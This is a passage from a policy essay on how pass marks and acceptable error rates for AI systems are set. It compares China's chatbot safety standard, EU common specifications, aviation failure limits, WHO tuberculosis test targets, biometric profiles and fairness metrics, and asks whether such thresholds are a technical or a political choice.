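The 90% mark appears in the main requirements. The other figures in the table and the sample sizes come from an appendix of reference methods. The main requirements also prohibit providers from using a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

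Setting limits on both kinds of refusal is a good idea, because a model that refused every question would do very well on safety and be useless. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and culture, topics that a cautious company might otherwise block altogether.

The 90% mark is less convincing because it combines very different risks in one average. The appendix requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each risk in the two most detailed groups. If a bank of 2,000 had exactly 50 questions on each of three such risks, a model could answer all 150 unacceptably and the rest well, and still score about 92.5%. A model could therefore pass even if it always helped with promoting terrorism. The same mark also applies to general chatbots and medical advice services, although the standard separately requires safeguards appropriate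 to the risk for important uses such as medicine.

Assessors are supposed to update the question banks at least once a month, while the percentages stay the same. This helps keep a fixed number relevant, since new questions can reflect new problems. But the difficulty of reaching 90% also depends on who writes the questions, and the standard specifies subjects and minimum numbers of questions but no measure of difficulty.

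A state-led process can include industry. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which provide such services, helped draft the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard grew out of a technical document of February 2024 and a draft of May 2024, so the process took little more than a year. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry.

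China's example also complicates the argument from accountability, because public control over a threshold only protects the people affected if they have some control over the public body that sets it. The Chinese government decided which answers count as errors, and several of its categories protect the state from criticism. A stricter pass mark for these categories leaves a person who wants to criticise the government worse off.

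### When a member state wants a stricter limit

Even in a democratic system, a public minimum can be too weak for some of the people it covers. In 2009, the EU adopted a directive with new limits for chemicals in toys. Courthouse News reports that Germany voted against it because it believed its existing limits for lead, barium, antimony, arsenic and mercury protected children better.

EU law allows a member state to ask the Commission for permission to keep stricter national rules, and Germany did so in January 2011. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 March 2012* (2012) rejected the German limits for arsenic, antimony and mercury, and allowed those for lead and barium only until July 2013. Germany challenged the decision, and in 2014 the EU's General Court upheld the refusal for the first three but annulled the decision on lead because it was contradictory. The Commission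 had meanwhile changed the EU's barium limit, so the court did not need to rule on barium.

Germany lost its appeal, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court, in line with the General Court, confirms the Commission's ban* (2015). The Court accepted that a member state may judge a health risk differently from the EU legislature, even without new scientific evidence. But the state must show that its own limits protect people better, and Germany hadn't done so for arsenic, antimony and mercury.

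This was difficult partly because the older limits restricted how much of a metal a child's body could absorb in a day, while the new ones restricted how much the toy could release, with separate values for dry, liquid and scraped-off material. A national limit could therefore be stricter for one kind of toy and looser for another.

A dispute about AI could easily run into the same problem. Suppose the EU required skin cancer apps to reach 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity on photographs from ordinary patients, while a member state wanted 93% sensitivity on photographs from specialist clinics. The state would have to prove that its rule was safer, but 93% might be easier to reach in a clinic with many advanced cases than 90% among ordinary patients. The German dispute took four and a half years from the request to the final judgment, and most of the apps would have changed substantially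 in that time.

The AI Act has a simpler procedure for common specifications. Under Article 41, a member state that thinks a specification doesn't fully meet the Act's requirements must explain why to the Commission, which assesses the complaint and can amend the specification. The state can't apply its own number in the meantime. Binding every provider equally means that a country that wants better protection has to persuade the others, or at least the Commission.

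However, Germany could challenge the figures in public, the Commission had to give reasons, and a court annulled the part where those reasons contradicted each other. Nobody has a comparable way to challenge a criterion that a provider writes into its own risk management policy.

### Whether the Commission could set numbers for AI

Common specifications would let the Commission set pass marks for high-risk AI without waiting for a new law. It may adopt them only when the standards bodies have failed in one of the ways listed in Article 41 and no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable period. The first condition seems to be met for accuracy, because JTC 21 missed the August 2025 deadline. The second depends on how long a period counts as reasonable. The accuracy project only started in August 2026, so the Commission could argue that no standard will be ready when the requirements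 for Annex III systems begin to apply in December 2027. It would have a weaker case on risk management, because that standard is due to be published in March 2027.

Before adopting a specification, the Commission would have to consult the AI Act's advisory forum, which includes companies, researchers and civil society. A committee of member states would then vote on it. Providers could still use a different solution if they justified it as equivalent, but this would be hard to do with a numeric minimum. If the minimum were 95%, a company whose app finds 90% of melanomas would have trouble showing that its app was equivalent.

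Such a number might not last, because the Commission has to repeal it after citing a harmonised standard on the same requirement. If the Commission set 95% for home apps in 2027 and then cited an accuracy standard that described only methods, the 95% threshold could be repealed and each provider could choose its own figure again. The Commission could avoid this by refusing to cite the standard, or by treating the level of accuracy as a requirement that the standard doesn't cover.

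The Commission doesn't appear to have adopted any common specifications for high-risk AI, and there are only faint signs that it intends to. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that one reason for postponing the requirements was to give companies access to standards, common specifications and guidelines first. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), in its summary of the June vote, also links the delay to having standards and support ready, but neither statement amounts to a plan to set thresholds.

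Another 2026 reform extends the use of common specifications in product law generally. In June, the Council of the EU announced a provisional agreement with the Parliament on "Omnibus IV", a package that introduces a procedure for the Commission to draw up these specifications under several laws. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications* (2026) lists regulations on subjects such as machinery, batteries, protective equipment and gas appliances, but not the AI Act, so the package leaves the conditions in the Act's Article 41 unchanged. It could still affect some AI indirectly, because machinery is now in Section B of the Act's Annex I and the Commission might use machinery law to set a numeric threshold for the software that stops a robot arm.

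The Commission announced in 2025 that it would also revise the New Legislative Framework and the EU's regulation on standardisation. Those revisions may matter more, because they directly concern the relationship between the Commission and the standards bodies.

### Speed, expertise and copied numbers

The usual objection to legal thresholds is that they go out of date, and the record on this is mixed. The European Commission's *Common Technical Specifications (CTS) for in vitro diagnostic medical devices* (2009) replaced the annex to the 2002 rules after seven years, and the current regulation followed after another thirteen. This is hardly faster than the ten years ISO took to revise its limits for glucose meters. But the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/... of XXX amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2024), a draft amendment, dates from August, less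 than a month after the current rules became compulsory, so the procedure evidently allows quick changes when officials want them.

Slow revision does less harm if the number is only a minimum. The blood test rules combine a fixed figure with a comparison against the best products on sale, so an outdated figure doesn't permit outdated products. The driving rules offer less protection against an outdated 10⁻⁷. Manufacturers are supposed to consider the state of the art as well, but one that simply adopts the figure in the footnote can point out that the Commission suggested it.

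Limited expertise is a more serious problem, and it can show in the wording of the rules. The HIV criterion requires that "all true positive specimens shall be identified as positive". But the same regulation defines a true positive as a specimen that contains the marker and that the device has classified correctly. Read literally, every test meets the criterion, because the infected specimens it misses don't count as true positives. Manufacturers and notified bodies presumably understand the criterion to mean all infected specimens.

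The law behind the Entry/Exit System contains a similar mistake. It defines the false positive identification rate as a share of the matches that a search returns. In eu-LISA's test, which excludes the traveller's own record, every returned match is false, so the rate would be 100% whenever a search returned a match. The 0.1% limit only makes sense as a share of searches. Specialists can correct such errors in practice, but a provider facing a fine might prefer the literal reading.

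The tests behind both rules are more carefully specified than most published evaluations of AI, so these errors don't mean that public bodies can't do the work. But the errors suggest that the Commission would need professional designers of such tests, many of whom work for providers or already sit on JTC 21. Even if a public body made the final decision, many of the same people might still write the draft.

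A law can set different thresholds for different products, though critics also worry that it will impose one number on products that have little in common. The blood test regulation has twelve annexes for different infections and blood groups, and the HIV annex alone has six tables for different kinds of test. This approach takes a great deal of detailed work, even for blood tests, where laboratories can usually establish the right answer. The Commission could also write separate rules for skin cancer apps used at home and tools used by dermatologists. More tables wouldn't help with recruitment software, because it has no comparable right answer.

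Public bodies also tend to take their numbers from what industry already achieves. The driving figure comes from existing accident rates, and EU rail safety targets also draw on past performance. Chinese AI companies helped to write the standard they have to meet. Such a number can at least remove the worst products and stop the others from getting worse. It is also realistic, whereas a minimum that no product could meet would amount to a ban that legislators had never debated.

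But a figure copied from current practice mostly reflects what companies or drivers have been able to do. If the best skin cancer apps found only 80% of melanomas, a regulator who adopted 80% as the threshold would be making the same decision as the providers, with more authority. To justify the number as a public choice, the regulator would also have to explain why missing 1 melanoma in 5 is acceptable, and be prepared to keep all the apps off the market if it isn't.

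## The case for thresholds set sector by sector

Dermatologists are better placed than the Commission or a software company to say whether missing 1 melanoma in 5 is acceptable. They know how often their colleagues miss one, how quickly the disease spreads and how an unnecessary biopsy affects a patient. Experts in other fields know their own field's failures similarly well, and some fields have used that knowledge to set a sector norm, which is a threshold for their own products.

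The case for sector-specific thresholds starts from the fact that tolerance for error varies between uses. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, the white paper that proposed separate profiles for each sector, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. Drafters of general standards avoid numeric values for the same reason. But the two tools can share many measurement methods, so general standards could fix the methods and leave each field to set the values.

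### Two proposals for layered standards

In Bisconti and Galisai's scheme, a general standard defines families of tests, such as how well a system performs on unfamiliar data and whether its stated confidence is accurate. The standard also contains "hooks", places where a sector's profile can insert its own targets. A profile for medical triage might require a minimum sensitivity and specificity over a stated range of prevalence, and confidence estimates that are equally reliable for different groups of patients. A rail profile could use the same tests with different values, so laboratories could reuse their equipment and expertise.

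The drawback is that providers need evidence for two layers, and notified bodies and authorities need to understand both. Bisconti and Galisai warn that each authority may assume another is responsible for a particular control. For instance, a health regulator might assume that the AI authority has examined how a skin cancer app handles blurred photographs, while the AI authority considers this a medical question.

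Tamponi and colleagues make a related proposal for robustness, in which each domain would have its own standard listing the changes in input that matter there and where in a system's development they can cause trouble. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks, with their known limitations. Providers could propose new methods and share their experience, but these contributions would be informational only until the standards bodies updated the official recommendations. The repository is meant to compensate for how slowly standards change, since a benchmark can become obsolete within months.

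General standards are not enough under either proposal. The JRC had recommended a few general requirements, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary, but it also expected the general ones to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues call this combination "hardly feasible".

Bisconti and Galisai want the profile to set targets that a provider has to meet. Tamponi and colleagues would leave more to providers, giving them a range of technical options and helping them select the right ones. If a company proposed 90% sensitivity for a home skin cancer app, an assessor could compare that figure with a target under the first approach, but under the second could mainly check whether the company had tested the app properly.

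The repository would probably be quicker to update than a sector profile, but its contributors would have an interest in recommending tests that their own products pass, and the standards bodies would need enough independent experts to notice. The difficulty with sector profiles is knowing what values to put in them. Aviation regulators have had to work out such values for decades.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

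For large aeroplanes, the limit for a failure that would cause a catastrophe is one in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities, which coordinated European aviation rules before the EU had its own agency, derives the number from past accidents:

1. Aeroplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours (10⁻⁶).
2. About 10% of these accidents resulted from problems with the aeroplane's systems, which gives one per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷). New designs should do no worse.
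3. An aeroplane has about 100 failure conditions that could prevent it from flying on and landing safely. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among them gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

The third step is for convenience. Without it, engineers would have to analyse all the systems together before anyone could tell whether a design met the target. A fixed share for each failure condition lets the engineers working on the brakes check their result without waiting for those working on the flight controls. The guidance states that the figure of 100 is an arbitrary assumption.

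That assumption greatly affects the expected number of accidents, even though the final limit is tiny. Suppose 1,000 aeroplanes of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A single failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. If the type has 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the expected number of accidents is 9. If it has 300, the expected number is 27, even though every system has passed.

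The starting point is also less certain than it looks. The International Federation of Airworthiness puts past accidents due to systems at four per 10 million hours and describes the target of less than one as an intended improvement. Both accounts arrive at 10⁻⁹, but the Federation's requires systems to become at least four times safer, while the other keeps the past level of safety. So a sector norm can stay in use for decades without full agreement on what it was meant to achieve.

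The number also matters less than its fame suggests. According to *AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the agency began assigning probabilities to system failures in 1982 because aeroplanes were gaining more safety-critical systems. It wanted to keep this from raising the chance of a catastrophic accident, which the circular defines as one with multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The FAA intended the figures to supplement engineering judgement. A separate principle requires designers to assume that any single component will fail, however low its calculated probability of failure, and to ensure that the result is not catastrophic.

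The circular also distinguishes failures from errors. A failure is an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, while an error can be a mistake in the design or the software. No catalogue of failure rates covers errors, so aviation relies on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting them. When a machine learning system mistakes a shadow on the runway for an obstacle, the mistake is more like a design error than a broken pump, so 10⁻⁹ doesn't translate directly into a pass mark for the system.

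European regulators are now extending this process to machine learning. In November 2025 the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers both AI that assists people and AI that works with them, and addresses AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

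EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, describes how the two kinds of assurance fit together. Learning assurance covers the machine learning component and runs alongside the usual development process and safety assessment. The component has to meet requirements allocated to it from the surrounding system. As with the driverless vehicle's camera and radar, the limit for one component can be much looser than the limit for the whole. On a one-hour flight, for example, a component that fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent monitor that fails once in 10,000 would together meet a limit of 10⁻⁹. The sector's norm makes this calculation possible by setting how safe the whole has to be.

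Regulators published the 10⁻⁹ figure, so it would be misleading to say that the industry chose it for itself. The FAA based its recent rule changes on recommendations from working groups of an advisory committee. In aviation, setting thresholds by sector means having a specialised regulator that listens to the industry, so the case for doing so overlaps a good deal with the case for regulators.

### A minimum for tuberculosis tests, and a local setting

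In one example from medicine, the users have a larger role. Tuberculosis programmes often screen many people with a cheap triage test and follow up positive results with a more accurate and expensive one. At a consensus meeting in 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) set a minimum of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for new triage tests, and a preferred level of 95% and 80%. The specificity can be low because a second test catches the false alarms, as with blood tests for HIV.

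These figures guide developers and buyers but have no legal force of their own. They have become the usual benchmark for AI software that reads chest X-rays. Since 2021, the WHO has recommended such software as an alternative to human readers when screening people aged 15 or over. The screening programme chooses the decision threshold above which a person needs the second test.

One reason for a programme to choose this threshold locally is that the same score can mean different things in different places. Patients in one country may have more scars from old infections, or the clinic may use a different X-ray machine. One study that Tamponi and colleagues discuss addressed this by training a model on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and testing it on other images from that hospital and on an American collection that included other lung diseases. A decision threshold that gives 90%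 sensitivity in Shenzhen may give more or less elsewhere, so a programme has to check it on local patients.

The second reason is the cost of the follow-up tests. The table shows what a test exactly at the WHO minimum would do among 10,000 people (the prevalence figures are illustrations):

| | 1% have tuberculosis | 5% have tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 90 | 450 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 50 |
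| False alarms | 2,970 | 2,850 |
| Follow-up tests | 3,060 | 3,300 |
| Follow-up tests per case found | 34 | 7 |

If the first programme can only afford 1,500 follow-up tests, it can't use this setting for everyone. It might raise the decision threshold until the software finds 80% of cases and clears 86% of healthy people, which requires 1,466 follow-up tests and misses 20 cases instead of 10. That is below the WHO's minimum sensitivity, but it may still save more lives than screening half as many people at the approved setting or spending the money on something else. (At half the number, the programme would find only 45 cases.)

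The WHO's norm therefore determines whether a product is good enough to consider, and people who know the local disease rate and budget decide on its use. This division would suit many AI systems if the instructions for use included a way for deployers to check the system in a new setting. It is harder to reconcile with conformity assessment before sale, because the provider would have to show acceptable results for a range of settings.

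### Who fills in the values for face recognition

The closest thing to a layered scheme for a technology in Annex III is CEN/TS 18212, a series of technical specifications for biometric products. In March 2026, CEN approved Part 1, *Personal identification* (2026), for provisional application, initially for three years. After two years, CEN will ask its members whether to turn the document into a full European standard.

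The series centres on application profiles, which the final draft of Part 1 defines as sets of specifications, requirements and acceptance criteria for particular areas of use. In Part 3, CEN names the quantities an evaluation needs, such as the minimum number of people in a test and the maximum number of failed matches, and leaves their values to each profile. Later parts describe tests for each technology. The tests for face recognition include whether a system can tell lookalikes apart, cope with poor light, and resist masks, make-up and faked video.

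Part 1 allows CEN's biometrics committee to write a profile as an annex to one of the later parts, or an external body to write one by following the rules in Part 1. A 2024 working draft from CEN required profiles to be public and mentioned governments and intersectoral associations as possible authors, so a banking association could write a profile for opening accounts remotely.

So far, the committee seems to have done most of the work for face recognition. The final draft of Part 5 contained six profiles, covering remote identity checks by video, two uses of digital identity wallets, supervised recognition under controlled conditions, attack detection systems, and access to buildings. CEN published Part 5 in the summer of 2026. Its profiles specify the applicable tests, their parameters and the criteria for assessing the results.

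National specifications supplied the starting point for some of the values, and a European committee then revised it. In CEN's early draft, *Personal identification — European requirements for biometric products — Part 5* (2023), only the first profile had substantial content, and according to an editor's note, the text came from a Spanish specification. The algorithm had to miss no more than 5% of true matches at a false match rate of at most 1 in 1,000,000, and an independent evaluation such as NIST's had to confirm this. The editors also planned to adapt the criteria to a French scheme.

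The same draft shows how limited time and money can shape a threshold. It said that its tests had been selected with both in mind. For realistic masks, it required at least 20 attempts to fool the system, and a product failed if any of them succeeded. Even if the attempts are independent, 20 unsuccessful ones only rule out success rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. A sector that fills in its own profile will have to make similar compromises, but they are easier to see in a public profile than in a provider's file.

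The profiles give rather poor coverage of the uses that matter most under the AI Act. Most cover confirming that people are who they say they are, which Annex III excludes from its list of high-risk biometric uses. None of the six titles mentions police searches. One profile covers supervised recognition, for which the 2023 draft gave automated border control as an example. In CEN's final draft, that profile took up one page and had none of the others' subheadings, so it probably contained few values, if any.

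Public authorities may not have to use the series. In a 2024 description of one part, DIN said that national rules would prevail if they conflicted with the series. Another DIN description left each government to decide whether the evaluation applied to its own systems. The published Part 5 says only that national regulations and requirements can apply.

Another gap is that, under Part 1, the organisation requesting the evaluation states which profile applies, and that organisation may be the manufacturer. A manufacturer could have its product certified for access to an office building, where staff cooperate and the camera is fixed, and then sell it to a shopping centre. The certificate must name the profile, but the buyer would need to know enough to notice that the profile does not match the intended use.

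CEN/TS 18212 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because it is not a harmonised standard. That might change for Part 5. According to DIN's *Personal identification*, a project to turn that part into a full European standard began on 31 August 2026. The Commission would still have to cite the new standard under the Act before it gave that presumption.

### Fields without a norm

The main objection to this approach is that several areas of Annex III have no record comparable to those that aviation and medicine draw on. Repeating the aviation derivation for recruitment software shows what is missing.

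In hiring, the first step, counting past accidents, might mean counting suitable applicants whom employers wrongly rejected, but employers rarely find out about these cases. The second step, working out what share of the errors comes from software, requires knowing how often human recruiters make the same mistake. The third step would divide a tolerable total among the causes of error, but there is no agreed total. The four-fifths rule in the United States is one of the few numbers in hiring, but it compares selection rates between groups and doesn't measure how many decisions were wrong.

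Welfare and education have somewhat better data. A benefits agency can count how many refusals a court or senior official overturns, and an exam board can count how many marks change after a complaint. But both figures cover only people who challenge a decision, and those with the least time, money or confidence may be the least likely to do that. A low rate of successful appeals could therefore mean either that the software is accurate or that many people harmed by its errors didn't appeal.

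Police face searches have a clearer definition of error, but the harm an error causes varies widely. An examiner may reject a false match after a minute, or police may lock up an innocent person because of it. To derive a threshold, police forces would have to record what happened after each false match, including those that led to a search or an arrest.

What counts as harm also differs between these fields. An employer may regard wrongly rejecting an applicant as a small loss if another good candidate is available, but the same error is much more serious for someone who has been unemployed for two years. Incident data would not settle how to weigh the two.

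### Who would speak for the sector

In aviation, almost everyone involved has a strong reason to prevent crashes. In a crash, the manufacturer risks losing sales, the airline loses an aeroplane, and the pilots could die. Health programmes also want to find as many cases of tuberculosis as they can afford to treat. The interests within each field don't coincide perfectly, but the people who set its norms are likely to take the main harm seriously.

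Recruitment is different because "the sector" would most naturally mean employers and the companies that sell them software, not the applicants who are harmed by mistakes. An employers' federation that set the acceptable rate of wrongful rejection would have much the same conflict of interest as a provider. In welfare the problem is even simpler, because the agency that buys the software might be the only body with enough expertise to write the profile, and it would then be setting the threshold for its own decisions.

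Trade unions are the obvious counterweight in employment, since they already negotiate with employers and their European confederation follows the work of JTC 21. But they represent people with jobs better than people looking for one. An education profile could involve teachers and students as well as ministries and exam boards. Profiles for welfare and policing could involve claimants' organisations, defence lawyers and data protection authorities. Many of these groups would need money and technical support to take part in years of committee work, and someone would have to decide which of them could vote.

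Even a carefully designed scheme can leave out the people it affects. The biometric series describes the consumer as an actor who takes no part in the evaluation, although it is done for their benefit. This is reasonable for laboratory testing, where travellers have little to contribute, but excluding them from writing the profile would be a mistake, because those whom a system wrongly stops know more about the consequences than the engineers do.

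Bisconti and Galisai offer a partial answer for cases where nobody knows the right threshold. A standard could require a staged release, in which a provider starts with limited use and safeguards, watches for harm and expands gradually. This could also produce the missing data. For example, if recruitment software rejected 1,000 applicants, the employer could interview 100 of them at random. If 8 were suitable, the software probably rejected between about 35 and 150 suitable people in total. Recruiters would still judge who is suitable, so their prejudices would affect the estimate, but if several employers used the same method, the field would at least have estimates to debate.

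A welfare agency would need stronger safeguards, because people in a pilot could lose the money they live on. It could let the software approve claims but have staff decide every claim the software would refuse. The agency would then learn how often staff disagreed with those refusals before anyone lost a benefit because of the software.

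## Whether an acceptable error rate is a technical or a political question

Suppose the welfare agency finds in a trial that its software would refuse 3 of every 100 valid claims. Counting the refusals takes statistical skill, but the agency can't tell from the count whether 3 is too many. One side holds that this question is political, because the threshold determines how many claimants lose money so that others get a quicker decision or the agency saves on staff, and a body without a democratic mandate shouldn't make that choice. The other side replies that politicians set the aim and experts turn it into numbers, as they do for most products.

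### Which part of the number experts can supply

In the earlier formula for skin cancer software, experts can estimate every input except *r*, the rate of untreated melanomas that people are prepared to tolerate. No study can discover *r*, although researchers could ask people what it should be.

The argument for letting experts set the threshold assumes that the legislature has already decided how much protection people should get, and that turning that decision into a required test result takes knowledge legislators lack. If both premises are true, a standards committee can choose the number without making policy. The second is hard to dispute, but the first depends on the law. For example, EU law on boats specifies maximum noise levels in decibels, so a committee only has to settle how to measure them.

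The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an "acceptable" residual risk without setting *r*. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) points out that this conflicts with the EU's own account of how product law works. The Commission has given the maximum permissible exposure to a hazard as an example of a political choice that must remain with lawmakers. By that test, the number of valid claims that welfare software may refuse is also a political choice.

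In practice, standards committees set the limits for glucose meter error and for dangerous failures in machinery, and both involve judgements about tolerable harm. Few people seem to mind, perhaps because the person who risks a wrong insulin dose also benefits from an affordable meter, and because everyone agrees that a wrong dose is bad. So a committee can reasonably set a limit even when doing so involves a political judgement. The objection that such limits should be set democratically is stronger when the people who bear the errors are not the ones who benefit, as in welfare and recruitment.

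### The objection to thresholds for fundamental rights

Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, accept that standards can set a level of fire resistance or the error rate of a machine's safety component. They object to thresholds for fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A threshold for such a system determines how much interference with a right people have to accept.
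2. That decision depends on the context and belongs to legislators, regulators and judges.
3. Standards bodies are private, industry leads most of their work, and they lack expertise in fundamental rights.
4. Harmonised standards should therefore define ways to measure fairness, without deciding which measure to use or what score is good enough.

Some of the support for the first premise is mathematical. COMPAS is a program used in the United States to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. Journalists accused it of penalising African-Americans by one measure of fairness, and its maker replied that it was fair by another. Both can be right, as an invented example with two groups of 1,000 people shows:

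| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the software flags | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Other people it flags by mistake | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

The software is equally sensitive and equally precise in both groups, but an innocent member of the first group is four times as likely to get a false alarm. More careful programming can't remove the conflict, because the four quantities are linked. If *p* stands for the share of the group who reoffend:

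false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × sensitivity

When *p* differs between two groups, the other three quantities can't all be the same for both groups, unless the software makes no false alarms or finds no reoffenders at all. The software in the table would pass a standard that required equal precision but fail one that required equal false positive rates. Statistics can't show which requirement is fairer. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, adds that developers can exploit this by picking whichever metric makes their system look fair.

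Gornet and Maxwell describe a similar problem with the single scores that NIST has proposed for comparing face recognition across groups. Suppose an algorithm's false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for four groups and 16 in 100,000 for a fifth. Its average is 4 in 100,000, the same as for an algorithm with that rate in every group, so a score that relies on the average would hide the disparity. The ratio of the worst rate to the best would reveal it, but that ratio is unstable. If a slightly different test gave those four groups a rate of 2 in 100,000, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8.

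The first premise therefore seems right, but it doesn't apply only to fundamental rights. If skin cancer software misses more melanomas on dark skin than on light skin, that failure is both a safety problem and unequal treatment. It would be difficult to let a standards committee handle the safety problem while reserving the unequal treatment for a judge.

The second premise has a practical weakness. A judge usually decides after somebody has suffered harm and brought a case, whereas conformity assessment requires an answer before sale. If neither the standard nor the legislature sets a threshold, the provider chooses one, and for most of Annex III nobody else reviews that choice in advance. Gornet and Maxwell recognize this difficulty and also question whether a provider can legitimately assess its own product's risks to fundamental rights. Their argument is a good reason to want a number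 from a legislator or regulator, but it offers little help to those who must work without one.

They also consider performance standards nearly impossible for AI at present, because a system's results depend so heavily on its data and situation. This overstates the difficulty, since the EU's limits for face recognition at its borders have been in force since 2019, although they apply to one system with one purpose.

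### Two proposals for leaving the judgement open

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed in 2024 that standards should provide for "ethical disclosure by default". In Gornet and Maxwell's account, the three argue that standards bodies shouldn't try to answer hard normative questions or seek consensus on them. Users, regulators and judges can assess a system in its context if they have the right information, so standards should specify what providers must disclose.

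Disclosure works only if someone who receives the information can act on it. A hospital can compare two products and buy the better one, and an authority can investigate. But a benefits claimant can't choose another agency, and a rejected job applicant will probably never see the documentation. Disclosure would make a later legal challenge easier, but a system with a high error rate could still go on sale.

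Gornet and Maxwell draw on work by Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino to claim that a standard can never determine which risks are acceptable, because the provider remains responsible for evaluating risks even when it follows a standard. The premise is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A manufacturer of glucose meters is also responsible for its product, yet a standard limits how many readings may be wrong.

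In a 2023 article, Fraser and Bello y Villarino discuss using reasonableness to decide how much risk management is enough. This standard would help an assessor who found that the welfare agency could halve its wrongful refusals by having staff check a few hundred more claims a month. But if halving them would take 50 extra staff, the assessor would face the same kind of trade-off as with the skin cancer apps and would again have to make a value judgement.

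### What happens when a committee avoids the choice

Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis that includes interviews with experts from JTC 21, finds that standards organisations avoid hard normative choices by keeping their texts general. These texts repeat principles from earlier AI ethics charters, of which Gornet analysed 436, and are too vague to become practical compliance measures. Gornet also finds that the emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists, who were under pressure to deliver good standards on time.

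Gornet argues that standards contain values even where they seem purely technical. The draft on computer vision, for example, accepts balanced accuracy as a correction when one class is rare. That metric weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so where 1% of people have melanoma, one missed melanoma lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms. In the specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have melanoma, one missed melanoma lowers it only as much as 4 false alarms. An evaluator who follows the draft may therefore weigh missed cancers against false alarms at a ratio that nobody proposed and that changes from one clinic to the next.

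Gornet recommends focusing standards on particular uses, where requirements can be more specific. That would make the value judgements easier to see, but someone would still have to make them.

### Whether interference with a right can have an acceptable rate

The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, has an annex on fundamental rights but leaves each provider to decide what risk is acceptable. Expressing that risk as a number is awkward when the harm is to a fundamental right. A limit of 1 in 2,000 is easy to understand for delayed cancer diagnoses, but "no more than 1 in 2,000 applicants may suffer discrimination" reads like permission to discriminate.

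The law is more varied than either example suggests. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as ethnic origin, and as Meding explains, it need not be intentional. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A company can sometimes justify such a criterion by showing that its aim was legitimate and its means were appropriate. More generally, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires authorities to balance rights against one another case by case.

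A permitted rate makes little sense for direct discrimination. If recruitment software marks applicants down for their ethnic origin, the employer can't defend itself by showing that this happened to only 1 in 2,000 of them. The sensible requirement is a design rule that forbids the software from using ethnic origin or an obvious substitute for it. For indirect discrimination, a court would consider the size of the disadvantage, the purpose of the criterion and the alternatives. A physical test that excludes more women than men might be justified for firefighters but not for office staff, so no single maximum difference between groups would suit all recruitment software.

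Many errors that affect rights don't involve discrimination, though. Software can refuse a valid benefit claim because it misread a payslip, or match a traveller to a stranger's photograph. Supporters of thresholds can reply convincingly that every system in use has an error rate, whether or not anyone has stated it. If nobody names an acceptable share of wrongful refusals, the software will still produce them, at a rate the claimants don't know. Replacing the software with staff doesn't avoid the problem, since officials also make mistakes.

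Opponents can answer that tolerating errors is different from authorising them. Criminal courts convict some innocent people, but no law specifies how many wrongful convictions are acceptable, and each innocent person is entitled to have the conviction overturned. If a standard permitted a wrongful refusal rate of up to 3%, an agency might tell a wrongly refused claimant that the mistake fell within the limit.

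That danger arises when one number decides both whether an agency may use the software and whether a claimant's result stands. A pass mark can settle the first question while every claimant keeps the right to a correct decision and an appeal. Blood testing already works this way. An HIV test can be fit for sale even though it gives some blood donors false positives, and no doctor would tell one of those donors that the result must stand because the test met the standard.

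The distinction matters for AI because the presumption of conformity covers the AI Act's requirements but does not replace discrimination law. A rejected applicant could still sue an employer whose software met every standard. The employer would cite the CE mark, which, as Gornet and Maxwell note, consumers often mistake for a guarantee of quality. A standard could reduce the confusion by describing its figure as a minimum requirement for market access rather than an acceptable level of interference with a right.

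### What the EU's Court has decided

The legal limits on delegation go back to a 1958 ruling by the Court of Justice, which held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use it can supervise, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had entrusted private bodies with a scheme that charged steel companies to keep scrap metal prices down, and Meroni, an Italian company, challenged its bill.

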